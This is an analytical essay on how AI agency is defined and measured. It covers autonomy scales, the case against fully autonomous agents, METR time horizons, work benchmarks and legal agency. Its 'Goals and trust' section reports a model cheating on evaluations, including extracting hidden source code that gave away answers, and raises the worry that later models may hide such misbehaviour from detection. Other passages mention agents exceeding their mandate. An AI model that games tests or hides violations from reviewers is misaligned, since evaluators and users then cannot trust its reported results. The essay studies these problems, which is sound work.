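Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent, yet their matrix gives an efficacy score of zero to an "AI agent" that can only observe. These are consistent if zero means "not an agent" instead of "the lowest grade of agent". The scales would then apply to AI systems in general, and a system with a zero for either efficacy or goal complexity would not count as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly treat goal complexity this way, saying that an entity at GC.0 isn't an agent.

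That removes the contradiction, but it makes the score depend heavily on the difference between observing and having a minor impact. Suppose a program watches an airport's departure boards and records delays. If nobody reads its records, it scores E.0 and is not an agent. If a traveller reads them and changes her flight, the program has affected the world through a person, so its environment is mediated and it scores at least E.2, the same efficacy as ChatGPT-3.5, even though the program does the same thing in both cases.

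Dung avoids this jump by treating any system that only gives people information to act on as having no efficacy. The chatbot with no tools has no efficacy on Dung's account but scores E.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Dung's rule suits someone who wants to know what a system can do unaided, but it would be a poor guide to risk, because a chatbot that gives millions of people bad medical advice could do more harm than a robot.

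### Four agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied their scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo picks every move itself, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. ChatGPT-3.5 needed a person to begin each task and check the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out longer series of actions and operate a computer. Both language models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. The Waymo car drives without a driver, though it may contact remote staff for help in unusual situations, and it has to balance safety, speed and comfort.

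We can use the profiles to rank some pairs of systems but not others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, so it is fair to call it more agentic than either. Waymo's car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and the profiles give no way to weigh the scales against each other. Dung expects this and doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

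Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a surprisingly low score for goal complexity, below a chatbot that writes letters, because their levels mostly measure how many subgoals a system has to manage. The score is surprising because they also compare a complex goal to a maze with many steps and many choices at each junction, and note that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms. By that comparison, winning at Go is about as complex as goals get. The scale seems to measure the structure of a goal rather than its difficulty.

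Each property is supposed to help regulators with a different decision. A system with little autonomy might need only an occasional review, whereas one at A.4 may need constant monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy helps determine how strict the safety rules should be. As goals become more complex, it gets harder to check whether a system has done what people wanted. Generality affects whether the rules for one industry are enough.

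### Autonomy as a design decision

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang grade autonomy on a separate scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that does calculations in the background all day and never reports to anyone can have a lot.

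The model, the tools and the computer are the same in each case, and only the user's role varies. The user always wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks.
2. **Collaborator.** They agree on a plan and divide up the work. The user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time.
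3. **Consultant.** The agent does most of the work and asks for her advice, for example on which studies to read closely. She can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to her only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential step.
5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report. She can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch, but nothing else.

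Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, as they stood in June 2025. More autonomy isn't necessarily better. A student may learn more from an agent at level 1 or 2, and an approver who has lost interest may approve whatever the agent proposes.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the environment. A certificate wouldn't measure danger directly. A level 4 agent that can do something harmful as soon as its user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that acts without approval.

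To test an agent's level, Feng and colleagues would first have it attempt some tasks with no help. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, the user would gradually get more involved until it reached that rate. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. But this procedure measures ability as well as design. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 85% if the user approves or rejects its proposals, and 95% if she also gives advice. With no change to its design, it is at level 5 if the testers require 65%, level 4 if they require 80%, and level 3 if they require 90%. As in the exact definition by delegated tasks, success and supervision are hard to separate.

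### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think that nobody should build systems at the top of the scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reviewed products and research and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. As a system becomes more autonomous, its developers and users decide less. At the lowest of their five levels, a model only produces output for a program to display. At higher levels it chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue. At the top it writes and runs new code.
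2. With more control, the system has more ways to do harm. An early mistake can spoil every later step, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it.
3. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can use, so they can block some dangers in advance. A system that writes its own code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw, and might find a way around the limits people set.
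4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to make up for this, and systems under partial human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, also cite a false alarm from 1980. Computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the error by checking one warning system against another.

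The incident is good evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about AI agents in general, because most mistakes do much less harm and are easier to reverse, and because a person can also make matters worse. Feng and colleagues point out that users might introduce errors if the information is too complex for them to follow.

Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope that it would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This seems right as far as it goes, since a system can help design a better crop without being able to overrule the people who plant it.

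Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" in their text as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". But their list of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which any ordinary coding agent does. A coding agent that works in a sandbox and asks before each command would be at the top of that list and near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. The argument is much more convincing if the definition keeps the reference to constraints, because the third step depends on the system being able to escape them.

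On that reading, the three groups of researchers mostly agree, and all object mainly to systems that can act in the world and that nobody can stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and limited in what it can do. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, but that careful development could be justified in a closed environment.

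### Problems with grading

The dimensions aren't independent. Bent acknowledges that a system with a better memory can also model its environment better and pursue more complex goals. Chai and Railton define autonomy as exercising the other six capacities on their list without outside control, so it overlaps with them by definition. Dung replies that, apart from goal-directedness, the five dimensions are at least conceptually independent. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, can plan and act for reasons as well as anyone but has very little efficacy.

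The dimensions can be correlated, which is a good reason to keep them separate, just as doctors record both height and weight even though tall people tend to be heavier. It is also a reason not to add the scores. If a better memory raised three of an assistant's scores, a total would count one improvement three times.

Levels also hide differences between agents at the same level. Two travel assistants might both be at level 4, but one asks before it buys any non-refundable ticket and the other asks only before it spends more than 5,000 euros. Bent answers that several dimensions still preserve more detail than a yes or no, and that people can add dimensions as needed. More dimensions would help here, but each one makes the profile harder to use. Someone who has to approve a particular assistant will learn more from its spending limit than from any grade.

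Finally, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold and where people use it. Tools can raise its efficacy, as can putting it into a service with hundreds of millions of users, and memory can raise its goal complexity. They ask when a changed agent becomes a different agent, and recommend regular reassessment for each deployment. This variation does little harm to their scheme as long as every profile states which model, tools and setting it describes, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to grade a model once and rely on the result.

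### Grading the travel assistant

Suppose a traveller asks her assistant to get her to Madrid by two o'clock for no more than 300 euros. It searches, compares and pays by itself, and asks her only if nothing fits the budget.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the flight-booking agent's autonomy is A.4 because it can do the whole job in ordinary circumstances and refers other cases to the traveller. Its efficacy is probably E.3, the score they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although paying online doesn't fit any of their environments. Its goal complexity is GC.3 because it divides the job into finding, choosing and buying a flight, and its generality is G.2 because it handles only travel. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is at level 4 because the traveller is an approver who has set the conditions beforehand.

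So far the two scales agree about autonomy. Now suppose she changes one setting, so that the assistant must ask before every search and every click. Feng and colleagues would rate its autonomy much lower, because they grade how a system is set up to work. Its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is unclear. They define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside control, which the assistant still has, so it should stay at A.4. But their levels also describe how closely the principal oversees the system, and she now oversees everything, which suggests A.1 or lower.

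The disagreement comes from the word "can", which may refer to what the assistant is able to do or to what its settings allow. Both are worth knowing, because the settings show how much it will do tonight without her, and its ability shows what it could do if she changed the settings back or the restriction failed.

Published grades for similar assistants also fall in the middle. Toner and colleagues rate a simple flight-booking assistant as moderately agentic. It scores fairly high on direct action, while the complexity of its environment depends on whether it uses fixed booking channels or the open internet. Bent gives a travel-planning assistant an intermediate grade on everything except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for learning, so their profile wouldn't distinguish an assistant that remembers a traveller's dislike of early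 flights from one that keeps offering them.

The assistant would get all the same grades whether the traveller's employer had authorised the flight purchase or forbidden it. A proposal from the GLIA Foundation, a nonprofit advocacy group, does take authorisation into account. It separates "agenticity", which is close to what OpenAI's researchers call agenticness, from "agentiality", the degree to which a system has real authority to represent its user. Bent cites the pair as an example of how unsettled terminology gets into policy debates, but agentiality is the only measure here that treats an agent as a representative.

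## How the definition changes the measurement of progress

People who define agency differently could judge the same upgrade differently and all be right. Suppose a company replaces a coding agent that can do ten minutes' worth of programming with one that can do a day's worth. Anyone who defines agents by delegated tasks will see a large advance, because programmers can hand over much bigger jobs. Anyone who defines them by perceiving and acting will ask whether the new version copes better in unfamiliar surroundings. A researcher who calculates maximum-entropy goal-directedness may find little difference if the old version pursued its small fixes just as consistently. Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have intentions, would see no progress towards agency.

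### Timing people to measure machines

The best-known measure for delegated tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average.
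2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates.
3. The AI system, working in a scaffold with tools, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises.
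5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Rearranging gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*:

*t*<sub>*q*</sub> = *h* × ((1 − *q*) / *q*)<sup>1/β</sup>

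GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient example. As tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A slope of about 0.815 fits that pair, and the conversion then works like this:

1. For an 80% success rate, (1 − *q*) / *q* is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.
2. The exponent, 1/β, is 1 / 0.815, or about 1.23.
3. Raising 0.25 to that power gives about 0.18.
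4. Multiplying 137 minutes by 0.18 gives about 25 minutes.

So a user who wanted an 80% success rate instead of 50% had to delegate tasks less than a fifth as long. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It also gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

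The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run by itself. Agents that succeed at a two-hour task are typically several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon means an average success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks, but the rate varies widely between tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who knows which group her bug resembles can therefore delegate much more safely than the average suggests.

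METR also does not count a job as long just because it has many parts. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### What the 2026 figures show

At the end of 2025, the longest published horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the tests contained few very long tasks, and the times for many of those were guesses. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more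 than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

By then the tests were nearly too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. That is about sevenfold growth a year, with an interval of roughly fivefold to elevenfold.

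The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the choice of analysis matters more as models approach the limit of what the tests can measure. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

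The human timings are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

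There is also some doubt about what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from this range, where tasks differed more in length than in difficulty.

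*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

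METR (2026) had drawn a similar contrast when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Tomašev and colleagues would have people delegate only tasks whose results someone can verify. Measured progress is fastest on those tasks, partly because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers.

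### Paid work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. An employer might prefer to know how much paid work agents can do.

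The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer more than 11 hours. Each system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

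OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals then compare an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

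These scores are from 2025 models and are too old to show what agents can do now, but the gap between the two tests is still useful. A GDPval task is a well-described piece of a job, with the relevant documents attached. A freelance project is a whole commission, often in a format that language models handle badly, such as video or 3D design. Both tests involve delegated work, so the kind of task explains most of the gap.

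More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models at the research group Epoch AI on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI set itself a goal in terms of delegated tasks. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies the principal, the class of tasks and the rough level of supervision, but not the success rate.

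A second OpenAI report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), helps fill that gap. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

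Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimated that the best model available on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tests, which was 133 times his central estimate for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

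The size of the gap is open to doubt. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a broader index of AI ability, not from a METR measurement, and the figure lies beyond the range in which METR trusted its tests. Real requests can also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests in an office were impossible for anyone, no agent could reach an 80% success rate there, even on five-minute jobs. Still, METR's findings about messy tasks suggest a gap too, so a manager shouldn't assume she can delegate jobs as long as the benchmark horizon.

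### Unfamiliar environments

None of these tests would satisfy someone who thinks of an agent as a system that perceives and acts. A coding agent might do well at paid work because its training included millions of similar programs, but fail in a new kind of environment.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, find out what each action does, and work out what counts as winning. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

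In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

Which company is ahead therefore depends on what we call the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the fairest comparison gives every model the same scaffold, and Fable leads by almost nine points. If the agent is the model together with its scaffold, OpenAI's combination solved everything, and there is no reason to mark it down for using software designed for its model.

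Sutton and Barto would normally treat the scaffold as part of the environment, so under their definition Astra's two scores come from one agent in two environments. If we count the scaffold as part of the agent instead, the scores come from two agents in the same environment.

A customer has good reason to care about the combination, because she will never use the model alone. A researcher studying what the model has learned will want the standard setup, though no setup is perfectly neutral, since a format that suits one model may handicap another. The value of the perfect score as evidence about unfamiliar environments also depends on what the adapted setup supplies. A better memory would help in any new game, but hints about these particular games would defeat the purpose of the test. Even on the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to more than 70% in only eight months.

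### How much autonomy users allow

Ability tests measure what an agent could do if its principal let it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models to find out what principals do allow. It defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which excluded chatbots without tools.

One measure was how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave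 them.

The gap between these turns of about 42 minutes and the nearly five-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't by itself support that inference. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is human working time and Anthropic's is elapsed time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the figures might not conflict.

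Neither the auto-approval rate nor the interruption rate measures autonomy by itself. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, which suggests more autonomy. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which seems to suggest less. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble instead. That seems plausible, since a user who approves each action beforehand has less need to interrupt.

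When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Under the exact definition by delegated tasks, this kind of change would most readily count as progress, because the agent succeeded more often with less supervision.

For customers' own agents, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, which it used Claude to classify. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These percentages weight every call equally, so an agent that makes 500 calls to edit a program counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single disastrous payment.

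Time spent with an agent is even harder to interpret. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Some may trust it with most of their work, while others may have to watch everything it does.

### Able agents, disappointing results

Mittal and colleagues' study of Reddit posts suggests how an agent can do well on tests and still let its user down. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task and identified 23 kinds of failure in how it behaved while carrying out its instructions. One user complained of having to "babysit" an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

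When Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users, one of the most common failures was an agent that kept running without making progress, which researchers had studied the least. Few participants had seen an agent expose sensitive information, a problem with an established research community. If researchers choose their benchmarks the same way, scores could keep rising while the everyday annoyances remain. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and others in which users often regretted delegating when an agent had exceeded its authority, even if they rated the final output a success, so a test of the output alone would miss their regret.

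Success on individual tasks can also add little to overall output. According to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A team that used to make 100 code changes for every 10 releases might now make 280 for every 13, or about 22 changes per release instead of 10.

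Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build may have become the bottleneck, or much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. We can't tell which from the totals alone, but they show why it matters that Falcone and Castelfranchi defined a task as an action paired with a result. Coding activity is a measure of actions, a release is closer to the result a company wants, and a download is closer still to someone benefiting from it. Progress has been enormous if the delegated task is "write this function", but modest if it is "get a useful product to customers".

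### Which systems get counted

Some people measure progress by counting agents, and then the definition determines the total directly. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, listed 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. They declined to choose a definition of "agent" and relied on the four properties from Chan and colleagues. A system had to show, to some significant degree, a combination of these:

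- It can achieve a goal without precise instructions for doing so.
- It affects the world with little or no human mediation.
- It behaves as if it were pursuing an objective.
- It plans and carries out long series of steps.

They also required that the system be a product or open source, with an exception for leading companies' systems that weren't yet on the market. They left out anything that didn't have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which excluded many customer-service systems. They also left out programs that could only propose code fixes, because these couldn't do a diverse range of tasks.

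Under the definition by delegated tasks, a program that reliably fixes bugs is an agent for fixing bugs, so excluding it would be a mistake. Casper and colleagues required breadth, which was reasonable because they were interested in agents' effects on society. But the requirement affects their results, even if the systems people have built stay the same. Of the 67 systems they included, 50, or 75%, specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. If they had also included 33 systems that answer customers' questions, the share would have been 50%.

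The index gave each named system one entry, regardless of version. It therefore showed when systems first appeared, about half of them in the second half of 2024, but not how they improved between versions, which is most of what a time horizon measures.

### Comparing two coding agents

People who agree to measure delegated tasks can still rank the same systems differently. Suppose a programmer is choosing between two coding agents. Agent A has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with a slope β of 0.6. Agent B has a 50% time horizon of four hours and a steeper slope of 1.2. Agent B also stops more often to ask the programmer questions, and the success rates below include the benefit of her answers.

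| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 8 hours | 4 hours | A |
| 80% time horizon | 48 minutes | 76 minutes | B |
| Success on one-hour bugs | 78% | 84% | B |
| Her time supervising each one-hour bug | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | A |

Agent A is ahead on task length and supervision, and agent B is ahead on reliability. Both agents succeed about 70% of the time on two-hour tasks. Agent B is more reliable on shorter tasks, and agent A on longer ones.

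If most of her bugs take about an hour, her choice depends on how bad a failure would be, as it did for the traveller deciding whether to check her booking. Agent B takes 20 more minutes of her attention but fails about 6 percentage points less often, so it is the better choice only if she loses more than about five hours to each failure.

Real models have changed places in this way. In the results that tdo collected, Grok 4 had a longer horizon at 50% success (1 hour 50 minutes) than OpenAI's o3 (1 hour 32 minutes). At 80%, o3 shared the previous record of 20 minutes with Claude 4 Opus, so Grok 4 must have been behind. Anyone who needed 80% reliability would have chosen the wrong model by comparing Grok 4 and o3 at 50%.

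### Goals and trust

Critics can object that task length measures neither whether a system pursues goals nor whether anyone should trust it. A striking case for the part about trust comes from June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

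| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The problem affects more than one model. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes to be illegitimate.

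A model that cheats on a test can still have goals. "Get the highest score" predicts its behavior in those runs very well, so the model might rate highly on a measure of goal-directedness for that goal and poorly for the one its testers intended. The time horizon can't distinguish between the two goals when both lead to a pass.

A defender of the measure can reply that it was meant to show how much work a system can complete, and that it also gives some information about goal-directedness and respect for the mandate. METR's long tasks can't be split into independent pieces, so a system has to keep its efforts organised around one result for many steps. Completing them is therefore indirect evidence of goal-directedness, although the scaffold may supply some of the organisation by storing a plan. METR also normally counts the use of forbidden methods as failure, so its success rate partly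 reflects whether systems respect the mandate. This scoring fits the exact definition by delegated tasks well, since a principal who sets limits wants a result that stays within them.

The reply is sound for violations that someone notices. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating, but a model that hid its cheating well enough would get a longer time horizon. METR has a similar concern. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

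Tests also miss some violations. If they check only the bug, the deleted file won't shorten the coding agent's time horizon. The programmer who has to restore the file needs a separate measure of how often the agent exceeds its mandate on tasks of the length she plans to give it.

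## Legal responsibility for a delegated task

Knowing how often a coding agent exceeds its mandate helps a programmer decide whether to use it, but not who should pay when it deletes a file that another program needs. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem in human agents. In law, an agent is a representative whose acts can create rights and debts for someone else.

### Agency in the common law

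Under the *Restatement*, which summarizes American common law, the principal and the agent must both consent to the relationship, much as in Falcone and Castelfranchi's strict delegation. The principal also has a continuing right to give the agent instructions.

An agent can commit its principal to a contract if it has authority to do so. It has actual authority to take a step when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that step. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the *Restatement*'s rule that actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent is authorized. For example, if a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately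 tells him not to spend more than 10,000 euros, a supplier unaware of the limit can probably hold the company to a 15,000-euro order, because purchasing managers commonly place such orders.

The agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. A human travel agent who secretly takes a commission for recommending one airline breaches this duty, even if the flight suits the client.

Different rules apply to accidents. An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The limit to harm caused in the course of the job goes back to *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a servant driving his master's cart. The master is liable for what the servant does on the master's business, including small detours, but not for a "frolic of his own". A client is usually not liable for the accidents of an independent contractor,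 such as a travel agency.

### Why software isn't a legal agent but can still commit its user

The *Restatement* excludes computer programs because a legal agent must be a person, with the capacity to hold rights and take on obligations. A company has that capacity although it has no brain, so the exclusion doesn't depend on the philosophers' doubt about whether software has intentions. A legislature could give programs the same capacity without learning anything about their minds. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents aren't legal agents today. He adds that the *Restatement* cites only one article for its position and none of the earlier scholarship that challenged it.

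A user can't get out of a purchase by pointing to this exclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

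Both laws call the program an "electronic agent", but the term requires only that the program start or respond to a transaction without a person's review, so a script that reorders printer ink would qualify. This definition is closer to the textbook one, a system that perceives and acts, than to the common law's idea of a representative.

Courts had reached similar results much earlier. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) cites a 1972 American case in which an insurer had to honour a policy that its computer had renewed. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the judges wrote. That reasoning works well for a program that follows its owner's settings but is harder to apply to one that ignores them, because someone still has to decide whether the unwanted purchase counts as the user's act.

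### The economist's principal-agent problem

Economists use "principal" and "agent" much more loosely. They apply the terms whenever one party acts for another, has different interests and knows things the other doesn't. The relationship between a company's shareholders and its directors is a standard example, but Kolt notes that it is not "true agency" under the *Restatement*.

Suppose a travel assistant can choose between two equally good flights, one at 250 euros and one at 280, and its maker earns a 12-euro commission on the more expensive one. If the traveller can't see the alternatives, she may lose 30 euros so that the maker can gain 12. She could compare the fares herself, but if she values the time that takes at 40 euros, she would do better to accept the overcharge. Economists count both the cost of checking and the remaining loss as costs of delegation.

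This problem can arise without anyone's consent. The program doesn't need to want money, because its maker is the one with an interest in the commission. If an economist treats the program itself as the agent, its "interest" is whatever goal best predicts its choices, which is the definition Dennett's followers use. The theory explains why the traveller might get a bad deal, but it doesn't determine whether she can recover the 30 euros.

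### What carries over to AI agents

Kolt uses both bodies of thought to analyse AI agents, by which he means systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He argues that these systems create problems lawyers and economists already understand, and that some of the usual remedies may not work on them. He doesn't argue that courts should treat the systems as legal agents.

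One of his examples is a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. Four familiar problems follow:

- **Information.** The agent will know much more than the user about what it has bought and why.
- **Authority.** She named no particular website or product, and presumably didn't mean "by any means, including fraud".
- **Loyalty.** The agent should serve her interests, and ask for her consent where appropriate.
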